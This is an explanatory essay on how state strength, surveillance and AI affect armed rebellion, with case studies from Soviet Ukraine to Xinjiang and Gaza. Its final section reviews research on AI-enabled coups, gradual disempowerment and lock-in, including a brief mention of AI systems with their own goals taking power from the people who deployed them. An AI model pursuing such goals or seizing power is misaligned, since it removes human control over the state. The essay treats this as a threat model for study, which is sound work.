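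## What form does armed resistance take against a strong state?

Guerrillas hide because the government's army would destroy them in the open. They would have less need to hide from an army as poorly armed as they are, and hiding in the countryside would no longer protect them if the police knew every village. A state's strength therefore affects how rebels fight as well as whether they fight at all.

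Kalyvas and Balcells (2010), in *International System and Technologies of Rebellion*, classify civil wars by how well armed each side is.

| | Well-armed rebels | Lightly armed rebels |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-armed state** | Conventional war (Bosnia) | Irregular, or guerrilla, war (Peru, Nepal) |
| **Lightly armed state** | Successful coup rather than a war | "Symmetric nonconventional" war (Congo-Brazzaville) |

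In Congo-Brazzaville, the state was too weak for the fighting to take the form of a guerrilla war. Its army collapsed in 1992, and party militias such as the Ninjas and the Cobras divided the capital between them with checkpoints. The militias fought mainly with small arms, and even the president relied on two militias.

Kalyvas and Balcells coded 147 wars by the weapons each side used in the first year.

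| Type of war | Began 1944–1990 | Began 1991–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 67 (66%) | 12 (26%) |
| Conventional | 28 (28%) | 22 (48%) |
| Symmetric nonconventional | 6 (6%) | 12 (26%) |

Only 54 percent of these wars were irregular, so Fearon and Laitin's account of insurgency leaves out nearly half. Kalyvas and Balcells attribute the shift after 1990 to the end of the Cold War. Soviet money, training and doctrine had turned many weak rebel movements into capable guerrilla armies, and most could not replace that support. Several African governments lost their foreign patrons at the same time and became so weak that poorly armed militias could challenge them. The breakup of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia gave rival factions tanks and artillery, so they fought conventionally.

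The link between a state's strength and the type of civil war is partly true by definition, because a war counts as irregular only if the state used heavy weapons and the rebels did not. Income per head does not predict the type, perhaps because most countries with civil wars are poor. Army size is a better predictor, and states with more soldiers were less likely to have a symmetric nonconventional war.

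Kalyvas and Balcells also propose that civil war does not occur where the state is about as capable as those of the advanced industrial countries, or where armed groups are too weak to sustain a military challenge to any state. Groups that weak can still operate as bandits, mafias or terrorists.

### Violence without territory

*How Armed Groups Fight* (De la Calle and Sánchez-Cuenca, 2015) argues that rebels' tactics depend largely on whether they control territory. Territory gives them somewhere to train recruits, store heavy weapons and gather a force large enough to storm a police station. Rebels without it have to avoid direct fights with the police, so they leave a bomb outside the station instead.

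They tested this on 122 armed groups active between 1970 and 1997, each of which had killed at least ten people. The attack data come from the Global Terrorism Database, which in those years also recorded a great deal of guerrilla fighting. A group counted as territorial if it had camps inside the country, maintained stable roadblocks or ruled local people. The next table shows the predicted mix of tactics for groups with fewer than 1,000 recruits during the Cold War.

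| Territory | Open attacks on places | Bombings | Assassinations | Kidnappings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 45% | 23% | 5% |
| Uninhabited land only | 45% | 31% | 17% | 7% |
| Villages or towns | 60% | 21% | 11% | 7% |

Larger groups also carried out more open attacks, but size mattered less than territory.

The coding makes this result more likely, because the database defines an open attack partly as one by a team that does not hide. Groups may also differ in ways that affect both their tactics and their hold on land, so comparing the same groups in different places is more convincing. Groups that ruled villages or towns fought as guerrillas in the countryside but as terrorists in the city. Bombings made up 11 percent of their attacks in most of the country and 35 percent in its two largest cities, where the state was usually in control.

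De la Calle and Sánchez-Cuenca argue that guerrilla tactics win territory only if the state is weak enough. This is their reply to the objection that the causation runs the other way, and rebels gain territory because they use guerrilla tactics. In Argentina, the Montoneros, a largely urban movement, tried to copy rural guerrillas in 1975 and 1976, but they failed to take any territory and went back to covert attacks. Most groups learn quickly what kind of state they face. The Red Army Faction in West Germany never tried to hold territory, while the Shining Path controlled large parts of Peru's Ayacucho region within a year of its first attacks.

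An armed group can hide in the countryside without controlling territory. *The repertoire of insurgent violence* (De la Calle and Sánchez-Cuenca, 2011) gives the example of the Maquis, who fought Franco's government in rural Spain but had to keep moving to escape the security forces. In separate data for 1998 to 2005, groups with territory killed an average of 166 people, compared with 15 for groups without it.

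*Rebels without a Territory* (De la Calle and Sánchez-Cuenca 2012) links these differences to state capacity, using income as a proxy. Insurgencies that hold territory are most common in poor countries. Violence by groups without territory peaks at middle incomes and is more likely in democracies and long-established states. West Germany had the Red Army Faction and the United Kingdom had the Irish Republican Army (IRA), so the paper's description of rich countries as free of both kinds of violence is too strong.

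### Inferring control from tactics

If control of territory shapes rebels' tactics, those tactics should indicate who controls a place. *Territorial control in civil wars* (Anders 2019) uses this idea to map control month by month in Colombia and Nigeria, where no front line marks it. The method divides each country into small hexagons and compares the amount of terrorism with the amount of conventional guerrilla fighting in and around each one. A predominance of terrorism suggests that the government is in control, while a predominance of guerrilla fighting suggests that the rebels are.

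A statistical tool called a hidden Markov model turns these clues into estimates. Anders uses five levels of control, but two are enough to show the reasoning. Suppose a hexagon had a 70 percent chance of being under government control last month, and control changes hands in 10 percent of months. Before we look at this month's attacks, the chance of government control is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

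Now suppose the month brings mostly terrorism, which happens in 60 percent of months under government control and 20 percent under rebel control. The chance rises to

(0.66 × 0.6) / (0.66 × 0.6 + 0.34 × 0.2) ≈ 0.85

The full model considers all the months together to find the most likely sequence of control. Anders sets the probabilities from theory and outside evidence instead of estimating them from the data, so the accuracy of the maps depends on the theory. A quiet month is also ambiguous, because there is little violence wherever either side has full control.

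Nigeria offers some support for the theory. In early 2015 Boko Haram fought the army mainly in contested areas and along the edges of its own territory, and carried out its terrorist attacks almost entirely in places the government held. After losing its strongholds to the army that year, the group turned to suicide bombings of civilian targets.

Even where a state controls the land, however, rebels may still have some control over the people, settling disputes and collecting money. The Modern War Institute, a research center at the US Military Academy, points out that Taliban courts operated a short drive from Kabul's embassy district while the government still held the city. Francis O'Connor describes how Colombia's M-19 built networks of supporters in cities where it held no territory.

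### Western Ukraine after 1944

The Soviet Union faced a rebel army far larger than any underground cell. The Organization of Ukrainian Nationalists and its military wing, the Ukrainian Insurgent Army (UPA), wanted an independent Ukraine. German intelligence estimated their strength at 80,000 to 100,000 in May 1944. *Examining the Authoritarian Model of Counter-insurgency* (Zhukov 2007) reports that by that fall they moved almost freely across about a quarter of Ukraine, an area with more than ten million people. They could do so because the German occupation had destroyed the Soviet administration there, leaving one of the strongest states in the world locally weak.

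After the Red Army won the open battles, the UPA split into small units and moved into the forests. The Soviet security police, the NKVD, then faced the problem that Fearon and Laitin describe. Most of its officers had never lived in Ukraine, and it had few informers because the rebels killed them and their families. In July 1946, 75 percent of 3,753 operations produced no result.

The Soviet police responded to the Ukrainian Insurgent Army (UPA) with enormous and often misdirected force. Soviet records for 1944 to 1946 list 476,360 "bandits and others", about five times the UPA's estimated strength. Of these, 23 percent were killed, 53 percent were detained and 24 percent surrendered. Up to three-quarters of the people the NKVD killed or captured in 1944 were unarmed, according to *Population Resettlement in War* (Zhukov 2013).

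Zhukov explains with a model why a state in this position might deport people. Civilians join whichever side is less likely to get them punished. Let *ρ* be the number of people a side punishes and *θ* the share of them who really work for the enemy. The government gains support only if

*ρ*ᴳ*θ*ᴳ > *ρ*ᴿ*θ*ᴿ

where G stands for the government and R for the rebels. Suppose the rebels punish 40 people and are right about 80 percent of them, which makes 32 real collaborators. If the police are right only 25 percent of the time, they have to punish 128 people to match this, and 96 of those will be bystanders.

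A government can use deportation without knowing who supports the rebels. Suppose a district supplies 30 recruits to the government and 70 to the rebels, while the government brings in another 50 from elsewhere. If the government deports half the district, it has 65 recruits and the rebels have 35. Both sides lose local recruits, but only the government has a large supply from outside. The UPA had little foreign aid and almost no refuge across the border.

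To test the model, Zhukov used Soviet archives on 17,171 rebel attacks and government operations from 1943 to 1955. The Soviets deported people in 997 of the operations. The chance of deportation was 43 percent where the rebels were better than the government at punishing the right people, and 17 percent where the government was better. Zhukov then matched 160 cases of deportation with 160 similar cases without it and counted rebel attacks over the following 12 weeks. Deportation cut the expected number of attacks by 47 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 63 percent.

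The estimate comes from matching only a sixth of the deportation cases, and it would overstate the effect of deportation if rebels moved to the next district. But larger deportations were followed by fewer attacks than smaller ones, as one would expect if removing people deprived the rebels of support.

The war killed 127,454 people and the Soviets deported 266,206, according to estimates that Zhukov calls conservative. His earlier article gives 175,063 deportees for 1944 to 1952, at least three-quarters of them women and children. Moscow set deportation quotas, and local officials kept reserve lists of families with no rebel ties in case they could not find enough "rebel families". In September 1947 the government ordered the deportation of 20,000 families, and the police deported 26,644. They also took relatives hostage, displayed the bodies of executed suspects and burned forests.

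Governments have used forced resettlement in at least 90 of 307 counterinsurgency campaigns since 1816, and democracies did so about as often as autocracies. But few governments could have kept track of the people they resettled the way the Soviet state did. Its internal passports tied people to a registered address, and by 1948 the police had caught two-thirds of the 12,877 Ukrainians who had tried to escape from exile.

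The Soviet security services defeated the armed units by gathering better information. From 1947 they expanded their network of informers, held censuses and issued more passports. They recruited captured rebels to infiltrate the movement, and in March 1950 they killed the UPA's commander, Roman Shukhevych. That July the movement's leadership disbanded the remaining units, about six years after the Soviet campaign began.

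Zhukov doubts that so much brutality helped. The police broke promises of amnesty, and the share of rebels who surrendered fell from 32 to 16 percent between 1945 and 1946. Some officers dressed as rebels and raided villages to discredit the UPA, but villagers often recognized them. These failures probably lengthened the war, yet the results for deportation suggest that cruelty can work for a state strong enough to sustain it. The rebels also lost sympathy by terrorizing civilians.

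The Baltic states went through a similar war. Lithuania's "forest brothers" had about 30,000 fighters at their height in 1945, and Soviet forces killed around 20,000 of them over the next eight years. In March 1949 the Soviets deported more than 90,000 people from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in a few days, many of them farmers whose villages had fed the partisans. By the mid-1950s only scattered individuals were still hiding in the forests.

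### Northern Ireland

The IRA never had an army like the UPA's, but it lasted much longer. Early in the conflict it controlled "no-go areas" in Belfast and Derry, which the British army retook in 1972. De la Calle and Sánchez-Cuenca treat this as a brief attempt to hold territory by a group that operated underground for most of its existence. The IRA kept up its bombings and shootings until 1997, with occasional ceasefires. The conflict killed about 3,500 people, including those killed by loyalist groups and the security forces.

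Most estimates put the IRA's active membership in the 1980s in the hundreds. Northern Ireland then had nearly 30,000 soldiers and police for 1.5 million people, or about one for every 50. By Fearon and Laitin's reasoning, a government with this much reach should have caught a few hundred gunmen easily.

Small numbers help to explain why it did not. Suppose each member of a group has a 2 percent chance each year of leading the police to everyone else. A group of ten survives the year with a probability of

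0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

but a single band of 500 has a chance of only about 1 in 24,000. If the 500 divide into 50 cells that know nothing of one another, a betrayal costs them ten people and the other cells carry on. The IRA reorganized into small cells in the late 1970s for this reason. It paid for the change in scale, because a cell can kill a policeman but cannot govern a county.

The IRA's cells were far from secure. The British army had an agent, code-named Stakeknife, inside the IRA unit that hunted for informers. But the law limited what the British state could do with its information, whereas the Soviet police could deport a family because a son was missing. In the early 1980s prosecutors charged hundreds of suspects on the word of informers from paramilitary groups, and appeal judges later overturned many of the convictions.

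When Britain interned suspects without trial in 1971, often on poor intelligence, violence rose sharply and the IRA gained recruits, so too much restraint does not explain Britain's failure. The IRA also had supporters across the Irish border and in the United States. Its campaign ended in a political settlement, the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, which gave Irish nationalists a share of power.

### East Germany

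East Germany had a far larger network of informers than most states and no lasting armed resistance. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and between 170,000 and 190,000 informers in a population of 16.4 million, or about one informer for every 90 people. A would-be rebel who recruited ten friends ran a serious risk that one of them would report it.

The informers did lasting social and economic damage. The economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared neighboring counties on either side of regional borders, where the Stasi had recruited informers at different rates. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted others less and earned less. This comparison does not show how many rebellions the Stasi prevented. Soviet troops, who had crushed a nationwide uprising in June 1953, also deterred rebellion.

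Informers could stop a conspiracy, but they were less useful against a crowd that gathered openly. The economist Timur Kuran has explained why such crowds can appear without warning. Ten citizens might all dislike their government but differ in how many others must be marching before they join. If one will march alone, a second will join one marcher, a third will join two, and so on, all ten end up on the street. If the second citizen waits for just one more marcher, only the first marches. The Stasi could report that people were unhappy, but it could not know how many marchers each person was waiting for.

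In 1989 the risks of protest in East Germany fell quickly. The state, like Afghanistan's, had relied partly on a foreign power for its strength, and Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue the government. Hungary also opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out. On October 9 about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig. The authorities had thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen ready, but three local Communist Party officials signed a public appeal for calm, and no order to shoot came.

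Officials then began to act on their own. On the evening of November 9, after a confused announcement about new travel rules, thousands of people gathered at the Bornholmer Strasse crossing in Berlin. Harald Jäger, the Stasi lieutenant colonel in charge of passport control, received no clear instructions from his superiors and opened the gate.

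## Has digital surveillance made rebellion harder?

A state that watches its people through officers and informers has to pay them, trust their reports and keep them loyal. East Germany employed one full-time Stasi officer for every 180 people, and in 1989 officers such as Jäger stopped enforcing its rules. Reports also change on their way up, because officials hide failures from their superiors. If each of four levels of officials passes on 80 percent of the bad news it receives, the capital hears

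0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

or 41 percent of it.

Digital surveillance offers rulers a way around these problems. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, puts the number of surveillance cameras in China at 700 million, or one for every two people. China's leaders hope to see events directly instead of relying on officials' reports. Anita Gohdes, a political scientist who studies repression, argues in a 2024 CPH Tech Policy Brief that online surveillance also lets states reach groups they once struggled to reach, without spending years building up trustworthy local staff. This matters for Fearon and Laitin's argument because a government might learn what villagers are doing without a police post in the village.

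Most of the research on digital surveillance measures protests and arrests, and much less of it measures armed violence. Surveillance that prevents protests may not work against guerrilla groups.

### Facial recognition and protest

Chinese police tend to buy facial recognition after unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched police contracts with 9,267 episodes of local unrest from 2014 to 2020. A prefecture with one standard deviation more unrest bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. One contract, in Heilongjiang province, required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

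Because police buy the technology where they have trouble, a simple comparison could make it look as if facial recognition causes unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather. Unrest is more likely in some conditions than others, especially on days when people are also protesting elsewhere in China, and the police do not control the weather. They tested whether weather that favors unrest had less effect in prefectures that had already bought more facial recognition. With everything measured in standard deviations, they found

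effect of weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × facial recognition

An increase of one standard deviation in facial recognition therefore reduced the effect of the weather by a quarter. The reduction was more than half where police had also bought cameras, but cameras alone had no effect. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no significant difference, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local governments.

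The evidence is somewhat indirect. The estimate for facial recognition alone is only borderline statistically significant, and police who bought more of it may also have tightened control in other ways. Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests, and the rest were demands and threats reported in the news.

A newer study, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, presented in August 2026, supports the main finding with different data. It used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, particularly where cameras were dense. Cameras alone had no reliable effect on the total number of protests in a city. In the most heavily monitored places, they reduced protest within about 200 meters, though some of those protests may have moved a few streets away.

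The likely explanation is that cameras discourage people from protesting in front of them, while police can use facial recognition to identify organizers and visit or detain them before the next protest. But the city-level result is a correlation, and cities that buy facial recognition may differ from others in many ways.

People may also get used to being watched. Chen and Zhan find in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance* that surveillance in China makes people more likely to follow everyday rules, but that the effect fades as they learn the actual risk of breaking them.

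### Arrests in place of welfare

Better information can change how a government treats its opponents. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt*, distinguishes radicals, who organize protests, from moderates, who might join them. A government that cannot tell the two apart does better by keeping the moderates content through welfare and public services. Once it can identify the radicals, arresting them may be cheaper.

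Suppose a town has ten radicals, each arrest costs the government 1 unit, and a welfare program that would keep the moderates from rebelling costs 100. If one arrest in 20 catches a radical, the police need 200 arrests to catch all ten, and welfare is cheaper. If surveillance raises the success rate to one in two, they need 20 arrests, and the government has less reason to pay for welfare.

Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system that reached different parts of China at different times. Its first phase linked population databases to identity scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had completed this phase by 2005. Afterward, spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose 3.6 to 11.6 percent more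 in counties in those prefectures than elsewhere, depending on the method.

The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts. The number of political prisoners taken each year in these areas rose by almost 0.1 per county. The average for all counties was 0.13 a year. Welfare and farm spending had also grown more slowly in the places that completed the first phase early. Counties in those places spent about 29 million yuan more on security than other counties did, 31 million less on welfare and 10 million less on agriculture.

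Before the cameras arrived, arrests followed similar trends in pilot and other counties, which makes the comparison more credible. But the pilot counties also produced about 5 percent less grain. Xu treats this as a sign that local governments were investing less in farming, but it could equally mean that these counties were urbanizing faster, which might also affect protests and arrests. The difference in arrests had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that the rest had learned to hide.

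### The people behind the cameras

The political scientist Minxin Pei thinks accounts of China's surveillance exaggerate the role of technology. In *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (China Leadership Monitor, 2024), he describes labor and organization as the backbone of the system. He estimates from local yearbooks that between 9.8 and 15.4 million people, or 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population, serve as general informants, most of them unpaid. These figures exclude the specialized informants whom the police recruit. The Stasi's informers made up about 1.1 percent of East Germany's population, but they were secret police recruits, so the two groups are not strictly comparable.

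China has reduced its need for staff mainly in the full-time secret police. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) gives Pei's estimate that the police ministry's domestic security agency has about 100,000 agents. At East Germany's ratio of secret police to population, China would need more than eight million. Pei attributes much of this difference to the Communist Party's ability to assign surveillance tasks to universities, state companies and neighborhood committees. Deng, Demes and Chen, in *Xi Jinping's Surveillance State*, likewise describe how digital technology has merged with grassroots organizations. Other governments that buy Chinese cameras do not get these organizations with them.

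Surveillance by people is hard to expand quickly. Between 7.3 and 12.7 million people are on the two main categories of watch list that Pei describes, and officials or informants still have to check where many of them are. At sensitive times, such as the yearly session of the national legislature, local authorities may assign five people to watch one target. Watching 1 percent of ten million people this way would take 500,000 watchers, a quarter as many as China's uniformed police. Pei thinks the system could become overwhelmed if an economic slump drove another 1 percent of the population into protest or other antigovernment activity.

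Weber accepts that the system still needs people to knock on doors, but expects it to need fewer of them. AI already helps the police search cameras and decide where to send patrols, and the city of Hangzhou introduced a humanoid police robot in 2025. Robots could identify suspicious behavior but not arrest anyone. Beraja and colleagues found a smaller change of the same kind. Police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new officers worked at desks. Pei's description may therefore go out of date, though having fewer patrols is still far from policing without human staff.

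Surveillance has also failed to prevent some large crowds in China. In November 2022 thousands of people in several cities protested against pandemic lockdowns, many holding blank sheets of paper. In 2024 tens of thousands of students in Henan province took up cycling overnight from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng. The authorities had watched the rides for weeks but were still shocked by the size of the crowd. The students carried national flags and had no obvious leader to arrest, so facial recognition was of little use to the police.

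### Too many suspects

Because rebels are rare, a system that searches a whole population for them will mostly flag people who are not rebels. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue that every government has to choose between missing threats and accusing the innocent. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a real threat, and a system classifies 99 percent of people correctly. The table compares a search of a whole city with a search of a police watch list that contains half the city's threats.

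| | Whole city | Watch list |
|---|---|---|
| People searched | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Real threats among them | 100 | 50 |
| Threats the system flags | 99 | About 50 |
| Innocent people it flags | 9,999 | About 10 |
| Share of flagged people who are threats | 1% | 84% |

The watch list gives far better results, but it misses the 50 threats who are not on it. Anastasopoulos and Lian therefore think AI is much better at finding known opponents than at discovering unknown ones. A new guerrilla band is closer to the unknown kind, since its members may have no police record.

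Better technology could change this arithmetic, although they claim it cannot. If the system wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, the search of the whole city would produce about 100 false alarms instead of 9,999, and half the people it flagged would be real threats. Their stronger argument is that such accuracy is hard to reach because people wear masks, leave their phones at home and invent new code words, so the patterns that a system has learned stop working.

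Officials can falsify the data too. During the pandemic, a health code on people's phones determined whether they could travel. In 2022, depositors who had lost access to their savings planned to protest in Henan, and local officials reportedly turned their codes red to keep them away. Someone in Beijing looking at the data would have seen an outbreak instead of a bank scandal. Direct access to data therefore does not fully solve the problem of false reports, though China's leaders hope it will.

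A state can use digital surveillance to identify its opponents and still be unable to arrest them all. Iran's government installed AI-equipped cameras to detect women not wearing the compulsory hijab. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, this did not stop millions of people from protesting across all 31 provinces in January 2026. The government survived by using extreme violence and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

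### Finding rebels in a war

Syria provides some of the best evidence from an armed conflict. The government controlled most internet access through a state-owned company, used spyware, and forced detainees to give up their passwords. It also repeatedly shut the network down. Gohdes (2020) argues in *Repression Technology* that surveillance and shutdowns work against each other. Leaving the internet on lets a government find particular opponents, especially in areas it does not fully control. Shutting it off makes it harder for rebels to coordinate but also deprives the government of information, so its violence becomes less selective.

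Gohdes classified records of government killings by whether the victims appeared to be specific targets, and compared provinces with different levels of internet access. According to the CPH Tech Policy Brief, government violence tended to be highly targeted where the internet was on, and more of it was indiscriminate where the government had slowed or cut access.

Many killings in Syria went unrecorded, which could distort the comparison. In an early presentation of the work, Gohdes (2014) estimated how many by looking at the overlap between lists. Suppose one organization lists 100 killings and another lists 80, and 40 appear on both. The second list contains 40 percent of the killings on the first. If it contains the same share of all killings, the total is

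80 / 0.4 = 200

although the two lists together name only 140 victims.

This method can estimate how many deaths are missing, but it cannot show why the government cut access in some places. An army planning to shell a town may shut off the internet first, in which case the offensive causes both the shutdown and the indiscriminate killing. Gohdes also found that digital surveillance mattered less where the government had people on the ground. Online information therefore seems to partly replace local agents, as a weak state would need it to. Assad's government had years of practice at digital surveillance, but it still fell in 2024 when its soldiers stopped fighting.

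Mobile phones, like roads, can strengthen both governments and rebels. Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found that insurgent violence in Iraq fell when phone coverage expanded. One reason may be that phones let villagers inform on rebels without being seen talking to a patrol, which lowers *q*, the chance that the rebels find out. But Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach found that places in Africa with phone coverage were more likely to have armed violence, probably because phones help rebels organize. In Iraq, the government and its American allies had the forces to act on a tip, which many African governments lack in remote areas.

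### Xinjiang

The most intensive digital policing of a population that officials linked to militant violence has been in Xinjiang, in northwestern China. About 12 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, live there. In March 2014 attackers with knives killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming, in southwestern China, and in May a bombing killed 39 at a market in Ürümqi, Xinjiang's capital. The government blamed Uyghur militants and began a "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism. Some other incidents that it called terrorism may have been clashes between residents and police, but outsiders could seldom investigate them.

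The campaign became much harsher after Chen Quanguo took over as the region's party secretary in August 2016. The police built thousands of small street stations and set up checkpoints with face and identity scanners. They collected DNA, fingerprints and iris scans from much of the population. A system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform combined this information with data from phones, cameras and household visits. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's police app and found that it prompted officers to investigate people for behavior such as using too much electricity or avoiding their neighbors. *Technology, Repression, and Contention*, a dissertation with a chapter on the Uyghurs, draws on detainees' testimony, police data and satellite images to describe the wider system.

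People did much of the surveillance in Xinjiang. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 90,000 police and security jobs advertised in the year after Chen Quanguo arrived. The government also sent more than a million officials to visit and stay with families, many of whom could not refuse them.

According to a leaked police bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to what they called education and training centers and placed 706 in criminal detention. Anastasopoulos and Lian's arithmetic suggests that very few of these people could have been planning violence. But false alarms limit a government only if it minds detaining innocent people or fears how they will react, and the authorities in Xinjiang treated being flagged as reason enough to detain someone.

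Researchers commonly estimate that the camps held about a million people, and perhaps many more. Former detainees have described torture, sexual violence and political indoctrination. The birth rate in Xinjiang fell by about half between 2017 and 2019, while the government was enforcing birth limits through sterilization and intrauterine devices. In 2022 the United Nations human rights office concluded that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims may amount to crimes against humanity. China rejects this and says that the centers provided vocational training and that all trainees had graduated by the end of 2019.

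Chinese officials say Xinjiang has had no terrorist attacks since December 2016, although local authorities reported a knife attack that killed five people in February 2017. Independent reporting is too restricted to confirm the exact record, but there is no sign of a sustained insurgency, and there was little sign of one before 2016. The earlier attacks were deadly but sporadic, and no group held territory in Xinjiang or fielded hundreds of guerrillas there.

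The effect of surveillance technology in Xinjiang is hard to isolate because the government introduced it at about the same time as mass detention, new police stations, home visits and limits on foreign travel. It also introduced the technology across the whole region, so there is no similar area without it for comparison. Mass detention could have reduced violence by itself. Soviet deportations weakened the rebels in western Ukraine even though the police had only paper files and did not know who supported the rebels. Digital records probably made the campaign in Xinjiang faster and more thorough, and made it harder for people to hide. But it is not possible to tell from this case whether surveillance would have prevented violence without the camps.

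### The barrier around Gaza

Hamas's attack on Israel on October 7, 2023, shows that an armed group can defeat an advanced surveillance system if the people in charge misread the warnings. Hamas was a much stronger opponent than a hidden guerrilla band because it had governed Gaza since 2007 and could train thousands of fighters on territory where Israel had no police.

In 2021, Israel completed a new barrier along about 65 kilometers of the Gaza border. It combined a fence six meters high with an underground wall, sensors, radar, cameras and remotely operated guns. On the morning of October 7, 2023, Hamas fired thousands of rockets, used small drones to bomb cameras and gun posts, and broke through the fence with explosives and bulldozers. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

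The Israeli army published the main findings of its inquiry in February 2025. The inquiry found that more than 5,000 people had crossed from Gaza in three waves and overwhelmed the division guarding the border within hours. Intelligence officers had obtained a Hamas plan for a large invasion but thought it unrealistic. They believed that Hamas did not want a major war and that the barrier would limit any attack to raids at a few points.

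An inquiry by Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, reported similar failures a week later. The service had received versions of the plan in 2018 and 2022 but did not treat it as a serious threat. The inquiry also found that Israel had relied too much on the barrier and had too few human sources in Gaza. The night before the attack, Israeli intelligence noticed that Hamas members had activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards. Similar activations had happened before without an attack, so the commanders who discussed them decided to wait for more information.

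## Would AI-run infrastructure leave room for insurgency?

In both Xinjiang and Gaza, people decided what to do with the information that machines collected. In AI-run infrastructure, AI systems would make many of those decisions and run most of the administration, communications, supply and policing. No country has anything like this yet, so nobody can observe whether guerrillas would survive under it. But we can list the conditions that insurgents have relied on and ask which of them AI might remove.

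### Human rulers or AI in control

The answer depends partly on who rules. A small group of people might hold power and use AI systems to carry out their orders. Or AI systems might hold power themselves, with no human able to overrule them.

Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, focuses mainly on human rulers in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). It argues that a handful of people, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, but a leader would not need them if AI systems could do all their jobs. Forethought adds that if coup leaders unknowingly relied on AI systems with goals of their own, those systems could later take power from them.

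*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower way for people to lose control, in which no AI system has to plan a takeover. Governments and companies hand work to AI because it is cheaper or better, and because they would otherwise fall behind their rivals. People gradually lose influence, though they may still vote, and crime and petty corruption may even fall. There would be no coup to resist and no obvious moment to start a rebellion.

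*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) is mostly about AI in the hands of human governments and their opponents. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that at least matches people at all decision-making tasks. Bullock, Hammond and Krier borrow the idea that free societies survive in a "narrow corridor" between a despotic state and one too weak to keep order, and argue that AGI could push a country out of that corridor in either direction.

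*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI could run an institution that pursues the same goals for millions of years, whatever those goals are. But the paper assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution and have given it the means to defend itself. An insurgency would be more likely to break out before any institution was that secure.

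None of these works examines insurgency in detail. Applying their claims to guerrilla war is an inference that nobody has tested.

### Hiding, silence and local knowledge

AI could make it much cheaper to search for people in hiding. Police often look at camera footage only after someone reports a crime, but AI could analyze every feed live. Bullock and colleagues expect cheaper monitoring to lead governments to enforce existing rules more strictly and to watch more of daily life. Kulveit and colleagues think a state might learn to predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the government. But they have protests in mind, and guerrillas in thinly populated hills leave fewer digital traces than protesters in a city.

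AI might also reduce false alarms by combining clues. Suppose one person in 10,000 is a rebel, and each of several clues is ten times as common among rebels as among other people. If the clues are independent, the odds that someone who shows four of them is a rebel are

(1 / 9,999) × 10⁴ ≈ 1

or about even. A fifth clue would raise the odds to ten to one. But clues are seldom independent. If all of them merely pick out young men who live near the border, the later ones add little. The system would need several kinds of information about each village, as well as enough known rebels to learn what sets them apart, and a new movement provides few examples.

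Civilians' silence would matter less if cameras and other machines could detect what villagers are afraid to report. A secure way to send messages would also make it harder for rebels to find out who had informed. The equipment would have to keep running in places that rebels can reach, and villagers would have to trust that their messages were secret and that someone would act on them.

Rebels tend to know better than the government who is related to whom and who holds a grudge. AI could translate local languages and find connections in records, but much of this knowledge is not written down. Bullock and colleagues expect AI agents to gain unwritten knowledge by working alongside human officials. A government that dismissed its local police too early would lose the people its AI could learn from. It might then lose touch with villagers, as mechanized armies did in Lyall and Wilson's account.

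### Officials who pass on orders

Officials at each layer between a ruler and a village can hide failures or take bribes. Bullock and colleagues suggest that AGI could reduce this problem by reliably passing instructions from legislators to agencies. A single system could run copies of itself on many tasks at once, and the copies could share information. According to Kulveit and colleagues, AI officials would not take bribes, build their own power bases or challenge orders out of personal conviction, if people succeeded in controlling them.

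However, copies of one system could all fail together. Suppose a government has 1,000 officials who act independently, each with a 1 percent chance of betraying it. It should expect about ten traitors, and there is almost no chance that all 1,000 will betray it. If it replaces them with 1,000 copies of an AI system that has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, the expected number of failures is still ten, but there is now a 1 percent chance of losing the whole administration at once. The government would suffer fewer small betrayals but run a greater risk of sudden collapse.

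### Soldiers who do not refuse

Kulveit and colleagues point out that human soldiers limit a government in two ways: it cannot treat them, or the people they come from, too badly, and they may refuse its orders. Forethought is most concerned about fully autonomous weapons and robots that obey one person, because these would remove both limits.

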